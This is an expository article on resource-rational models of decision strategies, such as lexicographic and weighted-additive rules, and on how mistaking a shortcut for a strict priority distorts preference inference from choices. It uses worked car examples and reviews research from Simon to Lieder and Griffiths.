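# Resource-Rational Strategy Selection and Inferring Preferences From It

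## Two readings of the same choice: a strict priority or a shortcut

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people value from what they choose. Economists, psychologists and designers of recommendation software usually do this by assuming that people weigh everything that matters to them and then pick roughly the best option. Because weighing takes time and effort, people often use simpler rules instead, such as taking the option that is best on the one attribute they care about most. Resource-rational models, in which people make the best use of limited time and cognitive resources, treat such a rule as a sensible way to save some thinking by giving up some accuracy. Anyone who uses such a model to infer values from choices has to distinguish a stable value from a shortcut that the person took to save effort.

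### One choice, two explanations

A person is choosing between two cars, A and B. Each car has a score out of ten for safety, comfort and price, where a high score for price means a cheap car.

| | Safety | Comfort | Price | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person's weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Option A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Option B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7.0 |

The top row shows the person's utility weights, which measure how much each attribute matters to them. Car B is much better by these weights, but the person chooses A.

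How they reached this choice depends on their strategy, a procedure for turning information about the options into a choice (often called a "decision rule"). The weighted-additive strategy (WADD) multiplies each attribute's value by its weight, adds the results, and selects the option with the highest total, which here is B. The lexicographic strategy (LEX) selects the option that is best on the most important attribute and goes to the next attribute only to break a tie. Safety is the most important attribute here, and A scores 6 to B's 5, so LEX selects A without using comfort or price.

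When two options tie on the most important attribute, WADD and a lexicographic strategy can choose differently. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting* gives the example of two hotels that score the same on cost, which matters most, and differ on three other attributes. WADD favours Hotel A by 8 points. A lexicographic chooser would go on to the second most important attribute, where Hotel B leads 7 to 5, and book Hotel B.

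Now suppose a learner, meaning any person or program that tries to infer values from choices, sees the choice of car A and assumes that everybody uses WADD. Call the weight on safety w, and let the three weights sum to 1, so that comfort and price share 1 − w. A leads by one point on safety and trails by seven points on each of the other two, so it makes no difference how comfort and price divide their share. WADD takes A only if

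w × 1 > (1 − w) × 7,

which gives w > 7/8. The true weight is 0.5. A learner who settles on 7/8 believes that this person would give up seven points of comfort and price together for a single point of safety, when the person's real rate of exchange is one for one. Any advice that rests on this estimate will keep steering them towards cars like A, at a loss of 3.0 on their own scale each time such a pair comes up.

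On a rival reading, the learner is nearly right. Perhaps the table is wrong about this person, and they have a strict priority for safety, so no amount of comfort or money makes up for a less safe car. Then A was the correct choice. In either case the learner sees only one person taking one car, so it can't tell from that observation whether the person has a strict priority or took a shortcut.

The field uses the terms compensatory and noncompensatory for both strategies and values, which makes the two easy to confuse. A strategy is compensatory if enough of one attribute can make up for a lack of another, as in WADD, and noncompensatory if no amount of a less important attribute can make up for a deficit on a more important one, as in LEX. The person in the table has compensatory values but used a noncompensatory strategy. The person with the strict priority has noncompensatory values, and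 for them LEX takes the least effort and is also perfectly accurate. **A noncompensatory strategy does not imply noncompensatory values**, and a learner who infers one from the other mistakes a habit of thought for a moral commitment.

Inferring a strict priority from a choice like this is probably often a mistake. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986), reviewing earlier research, reports that the same person will use a compensatory strategy at some times and a noncompensatory one at others, depending on factors such as the number of alternatives and the time available. A strict priority for safety would not normally depend on how many cars were for sale. But this evidence is about people in general, so it does not settle whether this person was following a strict priority or using a shortcut when choosing between these two cars.

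Choosing B doesn't prove that the person weighed all the attributes, either. Elimination by aspects, another noncompensatory strategy, starts with the most important attribute, eliminates every option that falls below a cutoff, and moves to the next attribute until one option remains. With a cutoff of 6, car B is eliminated on safety and the person chooses A. With a cutoff of 5, both cars pass on safety, A fails on comfort, and the person chooses B, as WADD would. Because different strategies can produce the same choice, a shortcut can be mistaken for either a strict priority or careful deliberation.

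### Running a model of choice backwards

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions*, distinguish two jobs that a model of choice can do. A forward model starts from a person's beliefs and desires and predicts what they will do. An inverse model starts from what they did and infers the beliefs and desires. The usual way to get from the forward model to the inverse one is Bayes' rule:

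P(values | choices) ∝ P(choices | values) × P(values).

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each set of values was before the learner saw anything. The middle term is the forward model, which is how probable these choices would be for someone with those values. The learner multiplies the two for every candidate set of values and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. All the assumptions about how people choose are in the middle term. If those assumptions are wrong, the learner will infer the wrong values, and the calculation will show no sign of an error.

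The middle term is usually a model of noisily optimal choice, which assumes that people mostly pick the best option but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when the difference between the options is large. Ho and Griffiths note that rationality with some allowance for randomness is a common assumption in both interactive systems and econometrics. The standard formula is the softmax rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × utility). At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows they get closer to always choosing the best option.

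In the two-car example, the formula can account for occasional mistakes but not for consistent use of a shortcut. With the true weights and α = 1, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e³), or about 4.7 percent. If the person weighed everything and occasionally slipped, a learner watching a hundred such choices would see A about five times and could easily infer the weights. But a person who uses LEX chooses A every time.

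Suppose the learner compares two hypotheses, the true weights and an extreme set of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and starts with even odds between them. Under the extreme weights, car A comes out ahead by 0.6 and the chance of choosing it is about 65 percent. One choice of A therefore shifts the odds towards the extreme weights by a factor of nearly 14, and ten choices shift them by a factor of more than two hundred billion. The learner is then almost certain that the extreme weights are the true ones, which is false, and more data of the same kind would make it more certain.

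Letting the learner estimate the noise as well does not help. Under the true weights A is the worse car, so no value of α can push its probability above one half, and ten choices of A in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. With the extreme weights and a high α, the same ten choices are nearly certain. The fit improves and the noise estimate shrinks, which wrongly suggests that the extreme weights are correct. A softmax rule can account for errors that fall on both sides, but when departures always go in the same direction, the model fits them as preferences.

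Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, made this objection about a different kind of departure from optimal choice. Their example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still get their values wrong. They therefore put the departure into the forward model, building simulated agents that discount the future hyperbolically. Such agents give disproportionate weight to immediate rewards, so they make plans and abandon them when temptation is near. The learner then inferred the agent's preferences and the strength of its discounting together.

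In one case from Evans and colleagues, an agent walks to a place to eat three times, going twice to a doughnut shop and once to a vegetarian café. A model without the bias infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and attributes the café visit to noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and this probability rises as the prior probability of high noise falls. The result is only slightly above even odds, but it reverses the standard model's conclusion from the same data.

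Human judges tend to agree. In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, which had 120 participants, two groups saw an agent go to the café on earlier occasions. One group then saw the agent set off along the shortest route to the café but end up in the doughnut shop on the way. The other saw the agent reach the café by a longer route that avoided the shop. The first group gave its highest ratings to the explanation that the agent had given in to temptation, and the second to the explanation that the agent was avoiding it. This gives the approach only limited support, because the participants could be wrong about the agent.

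Allowing the learner more explanations also makes each observation more ambiguous. Evans and colleagues found that a few actions often fail to single out one set of preferences. For the agent who stopped for doughnuts, they inferred from their model that either the noise was very high or the agent had failed to foresee its own temptation. In the two-car example, a learner that considers both WADD and LEX will no longer be certain of the extreme weights, which is an improvement, but it still won't know the true ones. Whether it could ever learn them from choices alone is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on which choices it sees.

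The modeler must also choose which departures to include. Psychologists have compiled a long list of heuristics and biases, and Ho and Griffiths point out that it is hard to know which will dominate in a new setting. A learner that could use any of them could explain nearly anything. Resource rationality is attractive because it restricts the list by giving a reason for each item: people use a simple rule when the thinking it saves is worth more than the accuracy it loses. To use that reason, the learner needs a second unknown besides the weights, the thinking cost, which is the burden on the person of the time and effort a strategy takes. For the person with the two cars, this will be a rate per second, λ, times the seconds taken.

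### Where the idea of costly thinking comes from

Herbert Simon gave the idea its classic statement. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing power that organisms actually have. This approach later became known as bounded rationality. Simon treated limits on computation as constraints on the problem, much as an animal's top speed limits where it can go. He used two middle-game chess positions to show how much a simplification can reduce the search. Sixteen further moves allow about 10²⁴ variations, but by searching only for clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than a hundred lines.

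Simon faced the problem of the two readings himself. One of his simplifications sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. His example is a man selling a house who counts any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. The obvious objection is that the man would surely rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon gave several replies, including that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller never has both at once, and that the two-way sorting may only approximate a richer scale of values that the seller also has. In either case, an observer who sees the seller accept $16,000 and infers that he doesn't care about another $9,000 has mistaken his method of deciding for his preference.

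Simon did not say how a person should choose among several simplifications. Beach and Mitchell (1978), in *A Contingency Model for the Selection of Decision Strategies*, proposed that the choice depends on the problem, the surroundings and the person. In their account, the person wants the strategy that requires the least investment for a satisfactory solution. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach (1977), in *A Mechanism for Decision Strategy Selection and Some Implications*, had already described the mechanism as a cost-benefit analysis. Each strategy has a subjective probability of leading to the correct decision and takes time, effort and perhaps money, and the person selects the one with the greatest expected net gain.

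Christensen-Szalanski and Beach concluded from this that two pay plans with the same best outcome can call for different amounts of thought. One plan pays a $1,000 commission for a correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. The other pays a $500 salary plus another $500 if the decision is correct. Under the salary plan, only half as much money depends on being right, so the person should think less hard. An observer who ignored the effort of thinking might see the sloppier decisions and conclude that the person's tastes had changed. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach did not suppose that people consciously make these calculations. They also recognized the paradox that, on their account, a person may rationally select a strategy that is quite irrational by the standards of decision theory.

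Payne and colleagues made the proposal measurable. They broke strategies down into elementary mental steps, so that the number of steps could serve as a measure of effort, and used computer simulations to find out which strategies do well in which settings. They then ran two experiments that recorded how people went through the information, and found that people were highly adaptive to time pressure and to the make-up of the alternatives. This work is largely the source of the idea of the adaptive decision maker, who has a range of strategies and switches between them as the situation changes.

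Computer scientists reached a similar idea by a different route, because a program that spends too long computing the best move loses on time. According to Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the statistician I. J. Good had by 1971 distinguished perfect rationality from a "type II" rationality that takes into account the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied this idea to an Othello program, which soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions with the same evaluation function. This general approach, called rational metareasoning, means choosing how to think by comparing the benefit of each available way of thinking, minus the time and computation it uses.

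Deciding how to think itself takes thought, which creates a regress, and Russell and Subramanian observe that this higher-level problem is often harder than the original one. Psychologists who borrowed the idea had to address this difficulty, since nobody could save effort by first working out exactly how much effort each strategy would save. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) suggest that people learn from experience to predict, from a problem's visible features, how well each strategy will do and how long it will take.

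Such a person tries to maximise the value of computation (VOC). *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes Russell and Wefald's original version, in which each step of thought has its own VOC and the thinker stops when no further step has a positive one. Lieder and Griffiths define the VOC of a whole strategy as the expected utility of the choice it makes minus the cost of carrying it out. On the two cars, WADD yields 7.0 and LEX 4.0 before costs. If the person could foresee these totals, LEX would be the better strategy only where it saved more than 3.0 in thinking cost. But they can't foresee them without doing the sums that LEX avoids, so LEX has to be judged over all the choices in which they use it. It can therefore be the right strategy for that person even though it picks the wrong car here.

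## Listing the candidate strategies and pricing their effort

A learner who allows for shortcuts has to decide which strategies the person might be using and how much effort each one takes. The softmax model required neither decision, and a mistake in either can lead the learner to infer the wrong values.

### Ten strategies

A common starting point is the list of ten strategies that Payne and colleagues used in their simulations. Some of the strategies need a cutoff, which is the lowest score the person will accept on an attribute. The last column gives the car each strategy selects for the person with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

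| Strategy | Procedure | Car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted-additive (WADD) | Multiply each score by its weight, add up, take the highest total | B |
| Equal weights | Add up the scores without weighting them, take the highest total | B |
| Satisficing | Look at one option at a time and take the first that meets the cutoff on every attribute | Depends on the cutoffs |
| Random choice | Pick without using any information | Either |
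| Majority of confirming dimensions | Compare two options attribute by attribute, keep the one that wins on more of them, compare it with the next option | B |
| Lexicographic (LEX) | Take the best option on the most important attribute, go to the next attribute only to break a tie | A |
| Semilexicographic | As LEX, but treat a small difference as a tie | A, or B if one point counts as a tie |
| Elimination by aspects | Start with the most important attribute, drop every option below its cutoff, go on until one is left | Depends on the cutoffs |
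| Elimination by aspects, then WADD | Eliminate until only a few options are left, then use WADD | B |
| Elimination by aspects, then majority | Eliminate until only a few options are left, then use the majority rule | B |

Five of the ten strategies select B, so a learner who already knew the weights could rule those out if the person took A, but a learner who is trying to infer the weights can't rule out WADD, because it selects A when the weight on safety is above 7/8. The strategies also differ in how much they reveal. Equal weights and the majority rule ignore the weights, so a choice made with them reveals nothing about the person's values, while LEX uses only the order of the weights. Each cutoff, and each threshold for a "small" difference, is another number the learner doesn't know.

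Lists like this come mostly from the research literature. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988) used six of the ten strategies in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*. They picked these six because earlier studies had focused on them and because together they cover a broad set of mental operations. Those are good reasons to include the strategies in an experiment, but they don't show that any particular car buyer uses one of them.

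Another way to list candidate strategies is to ask people to think aloud. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, did this with 24 students using explanations of an AI system's decisions, either to predict a decision or to find a change that would reverse it. They found seven strategies. One, a rough calculation with the weights, resembles WADD, but others, such as following a decision tree from threshold to threshold, only make sense for that task. So a list that suits one kind of choice may not suit another. People can also report only the steps they notice.

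### Estimating which strategies a person uses

A longer list lowers the risk of leaving something out, but with enough simple rules, one will fit almost anybody's choices by luck. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, call this problem strategy sprawl. They propose a statistical test for whether to add another strategy to a person's "toolbox", the set of strategies the person uses.

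In their model, the person uses strategy j with probability β_j, and these probabilities sum to 1. The person also slips: with probability ε, they choose at random between the two options instead of following the strategy. The probability of a choice is then

P(choice) = Σ β_j × P(choice | strategy j).

Suppose the person with the two cars uses LEX 80 percent of the time and WADD otherwise, with ε = 0.1. LEX then gives A with probability 0.95 and WADD with probability 0.05, so the person chooses A with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

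Scheibehenne and colleagues use the Bayes factor to compare a toolbox model to a single-strategy model. The Bayes factor is the probability of the observed choices under one model divided by their probability under the other. Each probability is an average over all the values of β and ε that the model allows, weighted by their prior plausibility. A flexible model spreads its probability over many patterns of choice, so it assigns less to any one of them. An extra strategy therefore has to improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty for added flexibility.

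They first tested this on simulated people whose strategies they knew, each making 80 choices. When a simulated person always used one strategy and never slipped, the Bayes factor favoured the single-strategy model by 40 to 1, the maximum possible with 80 choices. When the person used a second strategy for 16 of the 80 choices, it favoured the toolbox by 19 to 1, and for an even mix by more than a million to 1. Slips weakened the evidence in all these cases. With ε = 0.5, the evidence fell to 4 for the single strategy and to 8 for the even mix, though doubling the number of choices raised the even-mix figure to 84.

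Scheibehenne and colleagues then analyzed an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, in which 40 people repeatedly chose between two options that differed on six yes-or-no cues. The feedback rewarded take the best (LEX applied to questions with a right answer) for half of them and WADD for the other half. In the last 48 choices, a toolbox of both strategies described 16 of the 20 people in the first group better than take the best alone did. In the second group, WADD alone described 14 of the 20 better than the toolbox did. The estimated share of take the best was 71 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second.

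Adding a third strategy, counting which option wins on more cues, made the description worse for most participants. This is weak evidence against the third strategy, because the experiment wasn't designed to detect it. Even a participant who used it without error every time would have produced a Bayes factor of only 15 or 8 in its favour, depending on the group.

A fixed mix of strategies has an obvious weakness, which is that the person uses LEX just as often on problems where it does badly as on problems where it does well. Mohnert, Pachur and Lieder (2019), in *What's in the Adaptive Toolbox and How Do People Choose From It?*, replaced the fixed mix with a cost-benefit rule. They estimated a toolbox and a price of effort, δ, for each person, and assumed that on each problem the person uses the strategy with the highest value of computation:

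VOC = expected payoff − δ × number of mental operations.

Mohnert and colleagues used data collected by Glöckner and Pachur, in which 64 people each chose between two gambles 276 times, in two sessions a week apart. The eleven candidate strategies were WADD, which for gambles means taking the higher expected payoff, and ten heuristics such as minimax, which takes the gamble with the better worst outcome. For each person, they started from the most accurate strategy and added others one at a time, keeping the toolbox that best predicted choices they had set aside for that purpose. They then tested it on further choices not used for fitting.

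| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| WADD for everyone | 65.8% |
| Best single strategy for each person | 69.4% |
| All eleven strategies, picked at random | 57.5% |
| Personal toolbox, picked at random | 65.7% |
| Personal toolbox, picked by VOC | 73.3% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 76.9% |

The personal toolboxes held 4.3 strategies on average. About 80 percent included WADD and 71 percent included minimax. Estimating each person's toolbox, instead of allowing all eleven strategies, raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points when selection was random, and selecting strategies by VOC added another 7.6 points. Without VOC selection, the personal toolbox predicted worse than one fixed strategy per person.

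The last row of the table, cumulative prospect theory, is a problem for anyone trying to separate shortcuts from values. The theory has no list of strategies and assumes that people process every gamble in the same way but distort the payoffs and probabilities, for example by giving extra weight to losses. It predicted choices significantly better than the toolbox model, with roughly its usual accuracy (*Using hierarchical Bayesian methods to examine the tools of decision-making* cites 75 to 80 percent as typical for two-option choices). A learner who went by predictive accuracy alone would therefore keep the model that attributes everything to subjective values, and would conclude that people used no shortcuts.

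Mohnert and colleagues point to studies of how people look up information, which find that people often compare gambles one attribute at a time, as heuristics require and prospect theory does not. They also think it unlikely that their eleven strategies cover everything people do, and they planned to add others, including some derived by computer. The toolbox may therefore have lost only because it was incomplete. But the model also predicted that people would choose gambles worth 143.4 on average, when their actual choices were worth 130.8, so it overestimated how well they choose.

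In both studies, the researchers could infer strategies from choices because they treated the values as known. Rieskamp and Otto's participants saw the importance weights on the screen, and Mohnert and colleagues took the value of a gamble to be its payoff in money. The learner in the car example has to infer both the values and the strategies from the same choices.

### Counting mental operations

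The learner needs a common unit to compare the effort of LEX with that of WADD. According to Bettman and colleagues, Shugan proposed in 1980 to count comparisons between two options on one attribute, but this works only for certain strategies, since WADD is mostly arithmetic. Huber and Johnson independently proposed counting elementary mental steps, the solution Payne and colleagues later used. These steps, called elementary information processes, include reading a number into short-term memory, multiplying it by a weight, adding two numbers, comparing two numbers and eliminating an option.

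Johnson and Payne (1984), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, compared the effort and accuracy of several strategies for choosing between gambles. They wrote the strategies as production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules, and ran them on large numbers of randomly generated problems. They measured effort by counting each strategy's steps, and accuracy by comparing its choices with a normative standard. They varied the complexity of the problems and whether the problems included dominated options, which another option matches or beats on everything. They found that some strategies came close to the accuracy of the normative procedure with substantially less effort. When Payne, Bettman and Johnson extended the simulations, no single heuristic did well in every setting, so someone who wanted to save effort without losing much accuracy would have to switch between heuristics.

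Counting steps gives multiplying two numbers the same weight as reading one. To find out how much effort each operation takes, Bettman and colleagues taught six strategies to seven adults and had them use each one on twenty hiring problems, with two to six candidates and two to four attributes. The computer hid every number until the participant moved the mouse to its cell, and cells opened only in the order the assigned strategy required, so the experimenters knew which operations each problem involved. They recorded how long each decision took and how much effort the participant reported.

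They then estimated how much time each operation added to the total. Reading a number took about 1.2 seconds, including the mouse movement. An addition took about 0.8 seconds, a multiplication 2.2 and an elimination 1.8. A comparison took less than 0.1 seconds, but strategies with many comparisons also have many eliminations, so the data could not separate those two estimates well. A model with these times explained 84 percent of the variation in response times. A model that counted only the numbers read explained 75 percent, as did one that counted all operations equally. The time for an operation did not depend significantly on which strategy it was part of, so a learner can estimate how long a new strategy will take by adding up the times of its operations.

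Seven people is a very small sample, and the experiment left out some of the work of an ordinary decision. The participants didn't have to select a strategy or remember what came next, and the screen supplied the weights. According to Shah and Oppenheimer (2008), weighted adding requires, among other things, recalling the facts about the options and working out how important each one is. Someone who has never considered how much comfort matters to them would find WADD harder than these figures suggest.

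### What the shortcut saves

For the two cars, LEX takes 3 operations (2 readings and 1 comparison), and WADD takes 17 (6 readings, 6 products, 4 sums and 1 comparison). If each operation takes one second and each second reduces utility by λ = 0.1 units, LEX's effort reduces utility by 0.3 and WADD's by 1.7, a difference of 1.4.

One second per operation is a round number. With the times that Bettman and colleagues estimated, the difference changes.

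| Source of the times | LEX | WADD | Extra cost of WADD at λ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One second per operation | 3 s | 17 s | 1.4 |
| Estimated time for each operation | 2.5 s | 24.0 s | 2.15 |
| Average observed for two options and three attributes | 12.5 s | 24.6 s | 1.2 |

The observed gap is smaller partly because participants who used LEX had to look up the weights to find the most important attribute, while the car buyer already knows it. The figure of 1.4 is in the right range, but it could easily be off by half in one direction.

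After subtracting thinking costs, WADD is worth 7.0 − 1.7 = 5.3 on this pair and LEX is worth 4.0 − 0.3 = 3.7. WADD is still better here, and would be until λ passed 3.0/14, or about 0.21. LEX is the better habit for this person only if the average loss from its worse choices is less than the 1.4 it saves in thinking costs per choice.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the problem. With six options and four attributes, Bettman and colleagues' participants took 154.5 seconds on average with WADD and 46.7 with LEX. If each second takes away as much utility as before, LEX saves 10.8 utility units, so a person with the same values could sensibly weigh everything in a smaller problem but not in this one.

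### What kind of cost is it?

Multiplying seconds by λ assumes that the cost of thinking comes from the time it takes. Lieder and Griffiths likewise treat a strategy's cost as mainly opportunity cost, the value of what else the person could have done with that time. This approach is useful because an observer can measure seconds. It also explains why λ should change with the situation, since a minute is worth more to someone who has something better to do, and people might learn what a minute is worth from how fast they have been earning rewards.

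Time can't fully account for why people avoid mental effort, though. Waiting a minute for a web page to load takes as long as doing a minute of mental arithmetic, but most people would rather wait. In Bettman and colleagues' data, the correlation between the time a decision took and the effort people reported was only 0.29. A second view is that people dislike mental effort for its own sake. Psychologists test this by letting people choose repeatedly between two versions of a task that pay the same, one of which requires more switching between rules. People tend to drift towards the less demanding version. This is good evidence that people dislike effort, as long as both versions also take the same time and lead to the same number of errors. Otherwise, people may be avoiding delay or failure.

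Information theory offers a third measure of effort, which is how strongly the choice depends on the facts. It is usually calculated as the mutual information between the options and the choice, in bits. This measure doesn't need a list of strategies, and it supports general theorems about what choices can reveal. But it can fail to distinguish LEX from WADD. Suppose that a person faces many pairs of cars, and that each strategy selects the first car in half of them. Both strategies follow fixed rules, so in both cases the choice carries exactly one bit of information about the cars, even though WADD takes 17 operations and LEX takes 3.

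The result changes if the measure counts the information the person takes in. If each score is equally likely to be any of ten values, reading one provides about 3.3 bits, so a person using LEX takes in 6.6 bits and a person using WADD takes in 19.9. This restores LEX's advantage, but the modeler is again measuring the effort of a procedure and needs to know which procedure the person used.

Penalizing only how much the choice depends on the facts has another problem. The best policy under that penalty is a form of the softmax rule, adjusted for how often the person takes each option overall. Like the ordinary softmax rule, it allows for mistakes but not for someone who consistently ignores comfort and price, because the penalty is no higher for using three attributes than for using one.

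For the car example, a price per second is probably the best of the three as a first approximation, because it distinguishes the two strategies and adds only one unknown. That price should vary from person to person. When Bettman and colleagues let the time and effort assigned to each operation differ between people, the variation their model explained rose from 84 to 90 percent for response times and from 59 to 80 percent for reported effort. People seem to differ more in how unpleasant they find the operations than in how fast they perform them. These differences may also affect which strategy people use. When free to choose, the three participants who were relatively slow at arithmetic searched in a way that suggested simpler, noncompensatory strategies, although three people are too few to establish much.

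Mohnert and colleagues also found that people differed in δ, the model's penalty for effort. People with a higher estimated δ made choices with lower expected payoffs (rank correlation −0.58). Part of this correlation comes from the method, because they estimated δ from those same choices, and a model of this kind can account for poor choices by raising the penalty for effort. They call δ an opportunity cost, but because it multiplies a count of operations, it would also reflect any dislike of effort.

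### How errors reach the weights

If the person's strategy is missing from the list, the learner has to explain their choices another way, and usually it can adjust only the weights. Suppose the same person chooses between car C, with scores of 9, 4 and 4, and car D, with 5, 5 and 5. By their weights C is better, at 6.5 to 5.0, and LEX also selects C. But this time the person uses the majority rule and takes D, which wins on comfort and price.

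A learner whose list contains only WADD and LEX must conclude that safety matters less to the person than it does. If the person used WADD, then w × 4 < (1 − w) × 1, so the weight on safety is below 0.2. If they used LEX, safety is not their most important attribute. The true weight is still 0.5. With cars A and B, a missing strategy led the learner to put far too much weight on safety, but here it leads to too little, so the learner can't correct the error by adjusting every estimate in the same direction.

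A wrong price does similar damage even when the list is complete. Suppose that the person can foresee what each strategy would give them on cars A and B and picks the one with the higher VOC. Using LEX instead of WADD loses them 7(1 − w) − w = 7 − 8w and saves them 14λ. As long as safety is their most important attribute, they take A whenever

w > (7 − 14λ)/8.

At λ = 0, this is the old bound of 7/8. A learner who fixes λ at 0.1 concludes that the weight on safety is above 0.70. If this person's true λ is 0.3 per second, the correct bound is 0.35, and the learner has wrongly excluded their true weight of 0.5 by setting λ too low. Replacing the round one-second figure with Bettman and colleagues' estimated times moves the bound at λ = 0.1 from 0.70 to 0.61, so the learner's conclusion about safety also depends on how long operations such as multiplication are assumed to take.

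Setting λ too high causes the opposite error. Someone whose real λ is 0.1 chooses car A only if their weight on safety is above 0.70, meaning that a point of safety is worth more to them than two points of comfort and price together. A learner who fixed λ at 0.3 would think the weight could be as low as 0.35, and might recommend less safe cars to someone who cares a great deal about safety.

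## Modelling how a person picks a strategy

A person can't pick the strategy with the highest value of computation by calculating that value for every strategy each time. To compare WADD and LEX on cars A and B, they would have to carry out both, at a total computational cost of 1.7 + 0.3 = 2.0 in the example, while using LEX instead of WADD saves only 1.4. They would then also know that B is the better car, so they would no longer need a strategy. Lieder and Griffiths note that a complete cost-benefit analysis would usually take substantially longer than just using the most accurate strategy.

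A rougher analysis would take less effort, but Rieskamp (2008) argues in *The importance of learning when making inferences* that the regress would remain, because the person would have to select a strategy for that analysis too. He adds that the person would have to put money, accuracy, effort and time on a single scale, and that nobody had turned the cost-benefit approach into a computational model of how people do this.

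In the two main accounts, people learn which strategy to use from past experience instead of calculating it. In one, they remember how much reward each strategy has brought. In the other, they remember what kinds of problems each strategy was good for and how long it took.

### Choosing what has paid off

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people come to prefer the strategies that have paid off for them. In their theory, strategy selection learning (SSL), a person has an expectancy q for each strategy, which is a positive number that rises and falls with the payoffs from using it. They select strategies in proportion to these expectancies:

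P(strategy i) = q_i / Σ q_j.

People don't start from nothing, because they have met similar decisions before. The starting expectancy is

q_i = r × a × b_i,

where r is the payoff for a correct decision and b_i is the person's initial preference for strategy i. These preferences sum to 1. The number a sets how firmly the person holds them. After each decision, the person adds the payoff to the expectancy of the strategy they used and leaves the others alone:

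new q_i = old q_i + payoff.

A loss lowers the expectancy, though never below a small positive minimum.

Take a person who gains one unit from a right decision and loses one from a wrong decision, with a = 10 and initial preferences of 0.4 for LEX and 0.6 for WADD. Five decisions might go like this:

| Decision | q for LEX | q for WADD | P(LEX) next time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
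| Uses LEX, right | 5 | 6 | 0.45 |
| Uses WADD, wrong | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Uses LEX, right | 6 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Uses LEX, right | 7 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Uses LEX, wrong | 6 | 5 | 0.55 |

If a were 100, the same five decisions would move P(LEX) only from 0.40 to 0.42. Experience can make a person just as slow to change strategy. After 100 successes in a row with LEX, this person's expectancies would be 104 for LEX and 6 for WADD. If LEX then became always wrong and WADD always right, each decision would narrow the gap by one unit, whichever strategy the person used, so it would take 98 decisions before they were as likely to use WADD as LEX. Rieskamp uses the theory to explain why participants in an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer were slow to adapt to new environments.

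SSL also allows for slips in carrying out a strategy. Nobody can see which strategy the person used, so Rieskamp assumes it was the one that matches their choice. When several strategies match the choice, he divides the payoff among them according to how likely each one was under SSL.

Rieskamp and Otto tested the theory in four experiments. In the first, which Scheibehenne and colleagues later reanalyzed, each participant made 168 choices between two investments, in seven blocks of 24, with feedback. In Lieder and Griffiths' reconstruction, each choice won or lost 15 cents, and the strategy that suited the environment won 92 percent of the time and the other 58 percent. The better strategy therefore earned an average of 12.6 cents per use and the worse one 2.4. Under SSL, both expectancies keep growing at those rates, so the person should gradually come to favour the better strategy but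 never quite stop using the other.

People did shift gradually. When the two strategies disagreed, participants' choices matched take the best more often over time if it performed better, and less often if WADD did. In all four experiments, the best-performing strategy also best predicted people's choices after enough practice. Rieskamp and Otto report that SSL predicted the choices better than three extended versions of the theory and a model in which people compare each case with cases they remember. According to Rieskamp, SSL gave people's actual choices an average probability of 0.74 to 0.79 in these studies, compared with 0.5 for guessing between two options.

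Rieskamp's strongest evidence for learning comes from an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, in which 24 people made 180 predictions about which of two shares would do better. A correct answer earned 7 pence, and each of six pieces of information cost 1 pence. Someone who bought all six could earn at most 1 penny per prediction, while someone who bought none and guessed would average 3.5 pence. If people weighed costs and benefits in advance, they should have used very little information from the start. When Rieskamp fitted SSL to their choices, the average initial preference was 0.59 for WADD and 0.41 for take the best. Of the 24 people, 14 started out preferring WADD, and participants learned to buy less information only later.

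This counts against a cost-benefit analysis made in advance, but perhaps less than it seems. Participants did not know which pieces of information were most reliable until the experimenters gave them a ranking after 60 predictions, and take the best requires that ranking. Before then, a person who had correctly worked out that information was too expensive still wouldn't have known which piece to buy.

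*On Adaptation, Maximization, and Reinforcement Learning Among Cognitive Strategies* (Erev and Barron, 2005) proposed RELACS, a model closely related to SSL. In RELACS, people keep a running average of each strategy's payoffs that gives recent ones more weight, and they choose among strategies more randomly when payoffs vary a lot.

### Predicting how a strategy will do on this problem

SSL and RELACS both assign one number to each strategy, which makes it hard to explain why someone would use LEX for one decision and WADD for the next. If LEX is better for half of the problems and WADD for the other half, the two strategies perform about equally well overall, and the person has no way to tell which one to use on the current problem. They could keep separate expectancies for each type of problem, but problems usually aren't labelled by type.

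In Lieder and Griffiths' model, the person uses visible features instead, such as the number of options or the size of the possible payoffs, to predict each strategy's utility U and time T. The VOC of strategy s is then

VOC(s, problem) = E[U | s, problem] − λ × E[T | s, problem],

where E[ ] is the expected value. Both predictions are weighted sums of the features f₁, f₂ and so on:

VOC(s, problem) ≈ Σ u_sk × f_k − λ × Σ t_sk × f_k.

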